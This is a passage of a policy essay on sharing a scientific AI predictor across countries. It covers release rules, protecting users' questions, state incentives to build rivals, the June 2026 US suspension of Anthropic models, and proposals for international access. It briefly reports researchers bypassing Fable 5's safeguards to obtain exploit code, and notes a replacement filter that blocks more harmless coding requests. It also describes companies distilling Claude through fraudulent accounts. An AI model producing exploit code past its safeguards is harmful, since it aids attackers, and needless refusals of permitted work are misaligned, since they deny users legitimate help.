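Each result took fairly little computing, but other mathematicians didn't have the model. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that each result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. *Frontier models, transparency and trust* (Hammersley, 2026) argues that unreleased models give a significant advantage to researchers at AI companies. It compares these companies to Bell Labs, which was also private and did some of the twentieth century's most important research. But unlike Bell Labs, AI companies also answer other researchers' questions while doing their own research.

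OpenAI took advice on the release from AGMAI, an outside group of nine mathematicians based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The group recommends how AI companies should present and release mathematical results. Its members take no payment from the companies and have no power over their decisions. One member, Hairer (2026), writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that they have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says it drew on the group's recommendations and set up procedures for revising and citing the papers.

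OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. A day is far too short to check hundreds of papers, and OpenAI had warned that results without computer-checked proofs might contain mistakes. Two months earlier, Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) had covered a dispute over whether the company was following academic norms. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians.

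Something like the Bermuda rule would suit an operator's own discoveries. Like the genome centres, an operator has plenty of staff and doesn't need to publish first to get its next job. It could announce within a day that it believes it has solved a problem, so that others can decide whether to keep working on it, and post the paper once people have checked it. It should also list the problems it failed to solve. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), and a mathematician choosing a project would like to know which of the other 3,600 or so the model couldn't solve.

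### The Copenhagen enzymes

The second dispute that autumn was about what an operator might learn from its users. On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) described a discovery that the company's agents had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA, and they come from viruses that infect bacteria. Their genes sit beside repeated stretches of DNA that resemble CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Nobody yet knows what the new system does.

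Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The team had shared its unpublished research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre told Anadolu Ajansı that Claude could access his project files on Google Drive and his Slack messages (*Claude'un "keşfettiği" buluş üzerinde yıllardır çalışan biyolog, "otonom keşif" tanımına şüpheyle yaklaşıyor*). He said he couldn't tell whether his work had led to Anthropic's result, but he questioned calling the result an autonomous discovery, because Anthropic had given Claude a narrow problem and data that experts had already processed.

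Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Anthropic's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), adds that the agents' session records show Claude noticing the odd repeats while reading the DNA itself.

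Anthropic's account is plausible. The DNA was in large databases, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told The New York Times that many people in the field knew about these systems. No public evidence shows that anything leaked from Mestre's conversations. But the session records can't show what was in the training data or why Anthropic's scientists pointed the agents at reverse transcriptases, so outsiders have to rely on the company's word for both.

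Mestre is giving up Claude anyway, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. If other scientists did the same with a predictor, it would receive their routine questions but not their best ones.

The search took about 950 agents 21 hours and 210 million tokens, or about 16 query slots at 13 million tokens each. That is less than one project's budget in the earlier example. The search didn't replace four years of work, since biologists point out that finding an odd cluster of genes is often easier than learning what it does. But once somebody knows which family of enzymes to search, the search takes little compute, so a rival who saw only the question would have much of what she needed.

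### Keeping questions from the operator

R&D World reports that Anthropic runs its own drug-discovery programme while selling a research product, Claude Science, to drug companies. This conflict of interest isn't unusual for an AI company. A predictor's operator could avoid it by doing no research of its own, and a public operator probably should. A company that built the predictor partly to make discoveries is unlikely to agree to that.

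The next best protection is to stop people from reading the questions. Staff need to read only the questions that the safety screen flags, so in the earlier example about 98% could stay sealed. If merit reviewers ranked project proposals instead of individual questions, they wouldn't need to see the questions either, though the proposals would need the same protection. The operator should record every time a staff member opens a question or proposal, and let an outside auditor inspect the record.

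The operator should keep charts of popular topics from its research staff, even if individual questions are sealed. If 40 laboratories started asking about the same enzyme in one month, such a chart would reveal that without exposing a single question.

Mestre wants clear rules on how long a company stores researchers' data, explicit consent instead of vague default settings, and controls on which connected services an AI can reach. He also wants companies to keep the data a model uses to answer questions separate from the data they train it on. These demands are reasonable, and the last is the most important for a predictor. If the operator trained the next version on users' questions, one user's unpublished idea could appear in an answer to someone else, even if no employee had read it.

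The operator's researchers should also enter their own project plans in the dated log before they start, and their questions should count against the builders' fixed share. If Anthropic had logged a plan to search reverse transcriptases before Mestre first discussed them with Claude, the log would have shown that the plan did not come from his conversations. A plan logged later would not have settled the question, but an auditor could then have checked who had opened his files.

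### Choosing a release rule

| Rule | Who gains most | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | Well-staffed laboratories, and people who didn't win a slot | Small teams that did |
| Release after a delay | Small teams that won a slot | Anyone who could have used the answer sooner |
| Public log of questions, answers later | People choosing their next project | Researchers whose main contribution was the question |
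| Secrecy for a fee | Companies | Everybody who would have built on the answer |

Immediate release would help some scientists in poor countries and hurt others. A scientist in Malawi who lost the draw could read all 10,000 answers. But if a chemist there who won a slot needs eight months to test her compound, and a laboratory in Boston needs two, the laboratory would publish first. By the earlier formula, she needs an exclusive period of more than six months. A mathematician who only has to check and write up a proof might need a few weeks.

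Six months seems about right as the default period for a researcher to keep an answer private, with 12 months for answers that need laboratory work. The period should end early if the researcher publishes. The operator should grant one three-month extension without asking for a reason, because people with heavy teaching loads or sick children shouldn't have to plead for it. Much longer periods would achieve little, because a rival might soon get a similar answer from an open model.

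Patents are another reason for a delay. European law generally doesn't allow a patent on an invention that is already public, even if the inventor disclosed it. If answers were released immediately, a university could lose the right to patent a drug before it had time to apply. That might be fine for a mathematical method, but companies may be unwilling to pay for clinical trials of a compound that anyone can copy.

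The log should publish only codes at first, then publish the readable questions when the answers come out. Publishing the questions immediately would prevent some duplicated work, but the Copenhagen dispute shows how much a question can reveal. Researchers who want collaborators could choose to publish their questions early.

Some answers should not follow the timetable. In an epidemic, the operator should release answers about the disease immediately. It could promise the laboratories that asked the questions credit in any paper that uses the answers. The operator should hold back dangerous answers. An answer that is safe to give a vetted virologist may not be safe for everyone, so the operator has to screen answers again before releasing them. If the screen flagged answers as often as it flags questions, this would add about 400 hours of reading a year.

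Companies that pay for secrecy should get it for a fixed time, perhaps three years, which is long enough to file patents and start developing a product. Permanent secrecy would let a company hide an answer showing that its drug doesn't work, and other laboratories would use their slots to find out the same thing.

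## Whether denying access leads states to build their own

A researcher who can't get a query slot can wait, ask a colleague or use an open model. A rich government can also build its own predictor, so an operator deciding whom to refuse needs to know how likely that is.

### When building is worth the cost

The following rule is only an illustration. Suppose a state builds its own system when

p(V − rA) > C

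p is the chance that the project succeeds, V is the value to the state of having its own system, A is the value of shared access, r is the reliability of that access (from 0 to 1), and C is the cost of building. The rule assumes that a state whose project fails keeps whatever shared access it had.

Suppose V is 100, A is 60, p is 0.5 and C is 30. If access is perfectly reliable (r = 1), the expected gain from building is 0.5 × 40 = 20, which is less than the cost, so the state doesn't build. If r is 0.5, the gain is 0.5 × 70 = 35, which is more than the cost, so the state builds. It starts building once r falls below two-thirds.

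A government cares most about having access in a crisis, which is when a cut-off is most likely. The share of days on which the service works is therefore the wrong measure of reliability here, because a three-week interruption still leaves it working for 94% of the year.

A short cut-off can also have permanent effects, because C includes only money the state hasn't spent yet. Once the state has spent 15 of the 30 it needs to build its own AI, finishing costs another 15. That is less than the expected gain of 20, even if access has become perfectly reliable again.

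Open models give states less reason to build their own. If a state without access could use an open model worth 45, building would gain it only 0.5 × 55 = 27.5, so it wouldn't build even if the operator refused it all access. Building makes most sense when the shared predictor is far ahead of open models. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, calls this gap the "frontier premium" and argues that the gap and the speed of AI progress should guide governments' choices.

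### Five programmes that followed a refusal

British scientists helped build the American atomic bomb during the Second World War, and the two countries' leaders agreed to keep cooperating afterwards. But in August 1946 the McMahon Act barred Americans from sharing nuclear secrets with any other country. Five months later a small group of British ministers decided to build a bomb, and Britain tested one in October 1952.

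The Act probably didn't cause Britain's decision to build a bomb, although it came first. Britain had already set up a nuclear research centre and approved a reactor to make plutonium in 1945. Margaret Gowing, the project's official historian, thought the decision came less from an immediate threat than from a feeling that a great power had to have such a weapon. If so, V was so high that even reliable access might not have stopped Britain. The Act mainly made the project harder, because British scientists had to work out for themselves what their former colleagues already knew. Building weapons also helped Britain regain access. Britain began testing hydrogen bombs in 1957, and a year later Congress changed the law and the two countries resumed sharing weapon designs.

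Europe developed its Ariane rocket after the United States had restricted, but not refused, access to American launches. In the early 1970s France and Germany needed another country to launch their two Symphonie communications satellites because Europe's own rocket, Europa, kept failing. The United States agreed to launch them if France and Germany used them only for experiments and didn't compete with Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. In 1973 European governments agreed to develop Ariane, which first flew in 1979 and later launched many of the world's commercial satellites. These governments had already been working on rockets for about a decade, but the American terms gave them a reason to continue despite Europa's failures, which were a good reason to stop. A predictor's operator could provoke the same reaction by answering a country's questions but forbidding its companies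 to use the answers.

India's PARAM supercomputer is the best example of a state starting a programme because it was denied access. In the 1980s India wanted to buy supercomputers from the American company Cray. The United States allowed the sale of one for weather forecasting but blocked a more powerful model, fearing India would use it for weapons research. In 1988 the Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, which finished the PARAM 8000 three years later. Indian engineers had already built a smaller machine of the same general type, but the national programme was new. The project had a good chance of success because the United States had withheld only the finished computer, and India could still buy the British chips that PARAM ran on.

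China's Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer was probably not a response to American export restrictions, despite its timing. In early 2015 the United States blacklisted four Chinese supercomputing centres, which stopped Intel from supplying processors to upgrade Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer. TaihuLight took first place in June 2016 using processors designed in China. But little more than a year is too short to design a processor and build a machine with 10 million cores, and China had put an earlier chip from the same family into a supercomputer in 2011. The ban had a clearer effect on Tianhe-2, whose engineers had to wait for a Chinese replacement part and finished the upgrade about two years late.

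China also began its space station program before the exclusion that people often blame for it. The government approved a plan leading to a station in 1992, six years before the first piece of the International Space Station reached orbit. Chinese officials later showed interest in joining the international station, but the United States objected, and in 2011 Congress barred NASA from working directly with China without special approval. China finished its own station in 2022. Membership might have persuaded Chinese leaders to build something smaller, but this was never tested. China now offers other countries room for experiments on its station, so it has also become a rival supplier of research space in orbit.

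Only India's programme seems to have started mainly because of a refusal. In the other cases, a government already wanted its own system, and denial strengthened the argument for funding it. But all five cases ended with something being built. Governments that gave up after a refusal are easy to overlook because they produced no rocket or supercomputer.

### Governments that gave up

American sanctions have a poor record of stopping nuclear weapons programmes that are already under way. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that this is because the countries with most to lose give up when threatened, or never start. He found that after Congress wrote such sanctions into law in the late 1970s, countries that depended heavily on the United States were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Similar pressure had already worked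 on South Korea, which planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. It cancelled the purchase in 1976 after the United States threatened its financing for a nuclear power station and the two countries' wider relationship.

An operator could make a similar threat by promising to cut off any state that starts building. The state would then lose its shared access whether or not its project succeeded, so it would build only if

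pV − rA > C

With the earlier numbers, reliability would have to fall below one-third, instead of two-thirds, before the state built its own AI. But the operator can make this threat only to states it still serves, since a state it has already refused has no access to lose. The threat could also backfire by convincing governments that the operator sees access as a way to control them, which would lower r.

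The nuclear comparison is limited because no treaty forbids a country to build a scientific AI. Nearly every government has signed a treaty on the spread of nuclear weapons, and most have promised never to acquire them. Without a similar agreement on scientific AI, the United States would find it hard to justify punishing Canada for trying to build one.

Denial can also work by lowering the project's chance of success. A state with no access builds if pV exceeds C, which in this example requires p to be above 0.3. If export controls on chips reduced p to 0.25, the state would not build, even if it resented losing the predictor. Denial is most likely to create a rival when a country is refused answers but sold everything it needs to produce its own, which is roughly what happened with India.

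### Access that helps a rival

Giving access can also create rivals. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they also faced military threats. India, for example, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use and that used heavy water from the United States.

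Civilian help gives a country trained people, equipment and sometimes material, so it raises p and lowers C. The link may not be entirely causal, because a government that secretly wants a bomb has a reason to ask for a civilian reactor first. However, Miller found in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to acquire weapons, partly because the programmes attract attention and give the country more to lose from sanctions.

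For AI, the nearest equivalent is distillation, because training on a stronger model's answers makes building a model cheaper and more likely to succeed. Suppose access to the predictor raised a state's chance of successfully building its own from 0.5 to 0.8. The state would then build even if access were perfectly reliable, because its expected gain of 0.8 × 40 = 32 would exceed the cost of 30.

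Banning a country doesn't reliably stop its companies from gaining access. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Its ban on customers in China had therefore kept out honest Chinese scientists but not companies willing to lie. Technical limits can also affect people they weren't meant for. According to *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (Constantin, 2026), when Anthropic restricted Fable 5 to keep Chinese laboratories from exploiting it, the strongest complaints came from Western researchers, and the company made some concessions.

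A predictor that answers 10,000 questions a year would be much harder to distil, because 16 million exchanges is 1,600 times its yearly output. The greater danger is the working behind each answer, which could run to millions of tokens. An operator could give users a proper explanation and show the full working only to trusted auditors. But if it publishes the answers after six months, a rival can train on them without ever winning a slot. Refusing slots to a country's malaria researchers would therefore do little to prevent distillation.

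### The cut-off of June 2026

The American order of June 2026 came just after Anthropic began sharing its strongest model, Mythos, more widely. The company had announced Mythos in April and limited it to selected organisations because it was better than human experts at finding software flaws. In early June, Anthropic extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, Winter-Levy reports. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying "more than 15", with users in health care, communications, power and water. Rieger's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (2026) reports that the Canadian government was among those that gained access that month. Anthropic then released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards for general use.

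On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

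The government was apparently reacting to a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Poireault (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide code for exploiting one. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

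Anthropic had given about 200 organisations a preview of Mythos, an earlier version, and a few of them could still use it, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, could not, according to Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

In a letter dated 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, Fortune (2026) reported. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed in exchange to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about any malicious use it found, and to help with standards for later models.

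Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new filter. Anthropic said the filter blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but admitted that it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Mythos 5 came back only for approved American organisations, so the fifteen countries did not get back what Anthropic had offered them a month earlier. ENISA started testing Mythos 5 in September, but not the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

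### How allies reacted

Within two days, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said "It is never a good idea to have one option", according to Gillies and Ma (2026), in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*. He added that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify". Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call". Gomez has an interest in that conclusion, since Cohere would like governments to buy Canadian AI.

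The order then overshadowed a summit of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, in the French town of Evian. Newsday (2026) reported that France's president, Emmanuel Macron, welcomed American recognition that the strongest models could be dangerous, but called the response "strictly nationalist". He warned that American AI companies could lose value if they suddenly cut off access. Andrea Renda, of the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, told Fortune (2026) that the other six governments were "quite annoyed and upset". Diplomats discussed access for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies.

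The order was reversed within three weeks, which should reassure foreign governments a little, but they should still worry about how it came about. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the decision was arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for danger. In August the administration reportedly completed a framework for the most capable models but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Foreign governments such as Canada's or France's therefore can't tell what would trigger the next cut-off or how long it would last. They would be sensible to assume a low r until Washington publishes its rules.

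Using a second American supplier helps less than it seems to, because one government has power over both. ENISA had already received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra before it got Mythos 5, as Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*. But in the same month as the Anthropic order, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted organisations under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). If each supplier were independently available 60% of the time in a crisis, at least one would be available 84% of the time, but if a single order can stop both, the chance of having access stays close to 60%.

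### Money spent since June

Budgets are a better test of whether the order changed anything than speeches about independence, which are easy to make. Macron promised more funding for French AI in case international cooperation broke down, but Newsday's report gives no amount. The European Commission also announced plans that month to support European AI. Both are weak evidence of a reaction to the order, because Newsday presents them as part of a distrust of American companies that was growing before it.

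The most relevant funding is from Canada and Germany for Scientist AI, a scientific predictor outside the United States. LawZero announced it three months after the order, when both governments had just lost access to American models. But LawZero began its work a year before the order, and C$300 million is the most the governments will spend in future, not a fixed sum. The cut-off may have made the decision to fund it easier, as the limits on Symphonie did for Ariane, or it may have had no effect.

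Other European efforts aim to secure access as well as independence. The Commission and ENISA are developing a plan for structured access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform that should be ready by the end of 2026. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes European allies as demanding access to American models while building their own AI for defence. A government can also start a small project to keep its experts employed, then expand it if access gets worse. The simple rule, in which a state either builds or doesn't, leaves out this kind of hedging.

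Few governments could build a full rival alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI by itself, but that several together could preserve some independence. In the illustration, a country working alone might have a 0.2 chance of success (p), so even if it were cut off completely, it would spend 30 for an expected gain of only 20. Three countries splitting the cost equally would pay 10 each and might have a better chance of success.

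A country can also try to make itself harder to cut off. Winter-Levy suggests that some middle powers seek a position in the AI supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to exclude them. This could raise r for much less than a new predictor would cost, though few countries make anything that AI companies can't buy elsewhere. Others may buy from China. Stratfor warns that American limits could help Chinese companies develop competing models and sell them abroad. An operator that worries about rival systems should therefore consider the countries that would buy from a competitor as well as those that would build their own.

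Less than six months have passed since the June order, which is too soon to expect a finished rival. Britain took about six years after the McMahon Act to build a bomb, and Ariane first flew about six years after it was approved. If the order changed governments' plans, their 2027 and 2028 budgets should include money for computing and staff beyond what they had already promised.

### A fuel bank for answers

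A government might not build its own predictor if it had assured access to someone else's. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has applied this idea to nuclear fuel. It keeps a bank of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough to run one large reactor for about three years, for countries that lose their normal supply for reasons other than technical or commercial problems. The bank's supporters hoped the guarantee would give countries less reason to build enrichment plants, which can also make material for bombs.

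In 2006, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, offered $50 million for the bank, with backing from the investor Warren Buffett. Governments contributed about $100 million more. The uranium did not arrive until 2019.

A country can buy fuel from the bank if it can't get any on the market or from another government, accepts IAEA inspections, and has no serious questions from those inspections left unresolved. It pays the market price so that the IAEA can refill the bank, and it doesn't have to give up its right to enrich uranium. The IAEA's director general decides whether the country qualifies, using criteria that the agency's board approved in advance. This is the best feature of the design, because the country's rivals can't vote on its request during a crisis.

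There is little evidence that the fuel bank has changed any country's plans. No country is known to have used it, probably because the ordinary fuel market works well. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in 2009, a decade before the bank had any uranium. The reserve is also small. A country with 20 large reactors would use it up in less than two months.

Iran's experience shows how a less secure arrangement can fail. In the 1970s the shah's government bought an indirect share in Eurodif, a French-based enrichment company, and lent $1 billion towards its plant. After the 1979 revolution Iran stopped paying and asked for its money back. It later asked for uranium from the plant, and France refused. Iranian officials have since cited this as a reason to enrich uranium at home. They may have wanted their own plant anyway, but the dispute gave them an argument that is hard to answer. A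 state that helps to pay for a predictor and then loses its slots could make the same argument.

The predictor's operator can't stockpile answers to questions that nobody has asked yet. The equivalent of the fuel bank would be a second copy of the predictor, running on computers in another country under international staff. Suppose the main service has an r of 0.6. The gain from building is then 0.5 × (100 − 36) = 32, so by the earlier rule a state would build. Now suppose the copy is slightly out of date, so access to it is worth 50 instead of 60, and it works in three-quarters of cut-offs. The copy then adds 0.4 × 0.75 × 50 = 15 to the value of shared access. This reduces the gain from building to 24.5, and the state no longer builds.

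A copy of the AI would be riskier than the fuel bank's uranium, because thieves could use it without any screening, whereas the uranium would need much more enrichment before anyone could make a bomb from it. The copy would also go out of date unless the operator kept updating it, and a government could block the updates. If a government had cut off the main service because of a real flaw in its safeguards, the copy might have the same flaw. The international staff should therefore run the latest version that passed an agreed safety test, and keep the same checks on users and questions.

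The founding agreement would also need criteria for opening the copy to a state. A state might qualify if it had lost access for 14 days and an independent official found that it hadn't broken the operator's rules. The members would have to decide beforehand whether a state that invades its neighbour still qualifies, since several European laboratories excluded Russia for doing so. Above all, the home government of the company that built the predictor would need to have approved the export of the copy and its updates before any crisis began. Without that approval, an order like the one of 12 June, which applied to foreign nationals everywhere, could make it illegal to let the international staff use the copy.

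## Proposals for internationally shared access to advanced AI

Most ways of sharing the predictor internationally, including putting a second copy in another country, would take an agreement between governments. Several proposals for sharing advanced AI already exist, though they are mostly about general models. They differ in what the members share, who qualifies, who decides and who can take access away.

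### A partnership led by the United States

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and the leading Western AI companies would train advanced models together. The allies would include Britain, several EU countries, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. The partners would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, because the current one would already be sold. They would then build a computing centre, probably in the United States, and train one model as a pilot. Every year or two they would decide whether to pay for a bigger one. If the project went well, chipmakers would sell it their best chips first, and private developers would join it or work on smaller models.

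The US government would make the final decisions. Belfield considers unanimity, one vote per country, and votes that partly depend on money, but he expects Washington to reject all three because it might face deadlock or lose a vote. The allies could raise concerns or leave. His model is the F-35 fighter jet programme, which sorts partner countries into three tiers that reflect how much each country pays, how much technology it receives and how early it gets access. He acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

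Belfield ranks the partnership above a purely private or national project on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, and the one on legitimacy looks generous. He bases it on several elected governments taking part, but only one of them would make the decisions.

The allies would have some bargaining power, because the United States depends on companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan to make advanced chips. Belfield suggests that if Washington excluded its allies, they could start their own project with Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He considers this a distant second-best, partly because the East Asian allies rely on the United States for defence against China. The allies might also need chips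 designed by NVIDIA, an American company.

### A "CERN for AI"

People often call plans for internationally shared AI a "CERN for AI". Some are for open research or AI safety, while others, like Belfield's, are for building the most capable models. In all of them, countries would pool their money to buy equipment that few could afford alone. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, with CERN as an explicit inspiration.

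Belfield thinks the comparison with CERN is misleading. CERN, ITER and the International Space Station have included rival states but have few military uses, whereas advanced AI has many, and spies could steal the model. He therefore rules out a joint project with China, though he would let the partnership share some safety test results to reassure its adversaries.

His objection is weaker for a predictor that gives out only answers. A chemist who learns that a compound will probably block an enzyme doesn't get a copy of the model, so the main danger is in the questions, which the operator can screen. CERN's decision-making would also protect allies better than Belfield's. CERN needed a two-thirds vote of its members to suspend Russia's observer status, whereas one government could suspend anybody in Belfield's partnership. The United States would probably prefer Belfield's version for the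 same reason.

### Answers from one centre or a copy in each country

Belfield describes two ways to give members access to the finished model. With central access, users in every member country send their questions to the partnership's computers. With national copies, the partnership transfers the model to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which can adapt it and answer questions from local users. He compares this to a plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations under international inspection. An international AI agency would check that licensees didn't pass the model on or train it to do something dangerous.

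| | Central access | National copies |
|---|---|---|
| If the host government wants to cut a country off | It can do so at once | It can withhold updates, but the copy still works |
| Protection against theft | One site to guard | Every site to guard |
| Screening for danger | One team sees every question | Each licensee sees only its own |
| Who sees researchers' ideas | A foreign operator | A licensee in their own country |
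| Unused capacity | Other members can use it | It sits idle unless the country shares it |

National copies would help most in a short dispute. The American order of June 2026 lasted 18 days, and a copy in Ottawa could have kept running throughout. In a longer dispute, the copy would go out of date, and open models would probably match it in about four months.

The host might also have a legal way to interfere. The June order required a licence for any "export, reexport, or transfer (in-country)", according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A similar order could forbid a Canadian licensee from giving other Canadians access to the copy on its own computers. Canada could ignore the order, but the licensee might not want to risk American penalties.

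The strongest argument against giving countries their own copies of the model is the risk of theft. Suppose each site has a 2% chance of having the model stolen in any year. Over five years, the chance of at least one theft is about 10% with one site and 64% with ten. After one theft, the thieves can copy the model as often as they like. When Belfield wrote in 2024, no AI company had security likely to stop criminal gangs or dishonest employees, let alone a hostile government.

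Some sites would be easier to rob than others. If nine sites each had a 1% yearly risk of theft and the tenth had a 10% risk, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 18%. Bringing the tenth site up to the standard of the others would cut that chance to just under 10%. The partnership should therefore inspect each site before sending it a copy, and refuse any member whose site fails, however much that member has paid.

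National copies also make screening harder. If a Japanese licensee refused someone's question, that person could send it to a Canadian one, or split a dangerous project among licensees in ten countries. The licensees could share the names of people they had refused, but several governments would then learn about honest researchers' interests.

On the other hand, some researchers would trust a local licensee more. After the dispute over the Copenhagen enzymes, a Danish biologist might rather send her unpublished ideas to a Danish public agency than to an American AI company.

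The cost of computing is a minor consideration. State C could answer 1,500 questions a year, as many as its reserved slots allow, on its own copy for less than $1 million of computing. Guarding the copy might cost more than the computing. But the 400 slots State C couldn't fill would go unused, whereas researchers elsewhere could use them under central access.

It is unclear whether national copies would make states less likely to build their own systems. In the earlier illustration, a state whose shared access is only 60% reliable gains 32 from building, more than the cost of 30, so it builds. Suppose a national copy is worth 50 instead of 60 because it is slightly out of date, but is 90% reliable. The gain from building then falls to 27.5, below the cost, so the state doesn't build. But its engineers would learn a lot from running and adapting the copy. If that raised their chance of building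 a rival from 50% to 60%, the gain would be 33, and the state would build.

A technical compromise may be possible. Belfield discusses chips that would start training a model only after every member had approved the job with a cryptographic signature. Members could control who runs a copy in the same way. If all five members of a group had to sign, and each was willing 95% of the time, the copy would be available only 77% of the time. If any three signatures were enough, it would be available more than 99% of the time, and no single government could switch it off. This assumes that the members decide independently, but they might not under American pressure. Such chips would also take time to develop.

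Until then, central access with one well-guarded copy in a second country seems better than a copy in every member state. It would protect members against many cut-offs in access, and there would be two copies to guard against theft instead of ten.

### The G7's "trusted partners"

The "trusted partners" idea from the G7 summit of June 2026 concerned models that American companies had already built. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports that delegates raised it with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at the opening dinner as an exemption from the ban on foreign users. Whether the partners were countries or companies would matter to scientists, because a country could share its access with universities, while a bank would probably keep it for its own staff. The plan may not have helped scientists in any case,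 since its purpose was better defence against cyberattacks, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

The summit ended without an agreed scheme. In Macron (2026), *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, the French president listed nine joint statements, none about access to models. He also promised a platform where democracies would set common standards for the most capable models and share what they learned about security. Ministers were supposed to finalise the platform in September.

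The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October and discussed sharing information about risks and incidents. They also considered a high-level group to coordinate their work but did not set it up, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. That account mentions no plan to share models.

The United States used the phrase "trusted partners" for American companies in its letter of 26 June, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. After the government lifted its controls, the government and Anthropic continued with Project Glasswing, under which the company had planned to give Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. However, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access. Some foreign organisations, such as the EU's cybersecurity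 agency, had access by late 2026, but only with the US government's permission.

CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor* warns that Washington could grant or remove this kind of access at will, and that allies would scramble to get on the list. Britain's experience supports the warning. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the Trump administration asked American developers not to show new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, but had dropped the request by October. Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, so other countries can hardly expect more reliable access.

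A partner might also get a weaker model than American users do. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) argues that the United States is moving towards offering different countries different versions of the same AI. Members of a shared predictor could check for this by sending it the same 300 test questions from inside and outside the host country. If the domestic version answered 80% correctly and the foreign one 70%, the gap would be almost three times the typical sampling error. Members would have to disguise the test questions as ordinary ones, or the operator could use the better version to answer them.

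### A call from 21 countries

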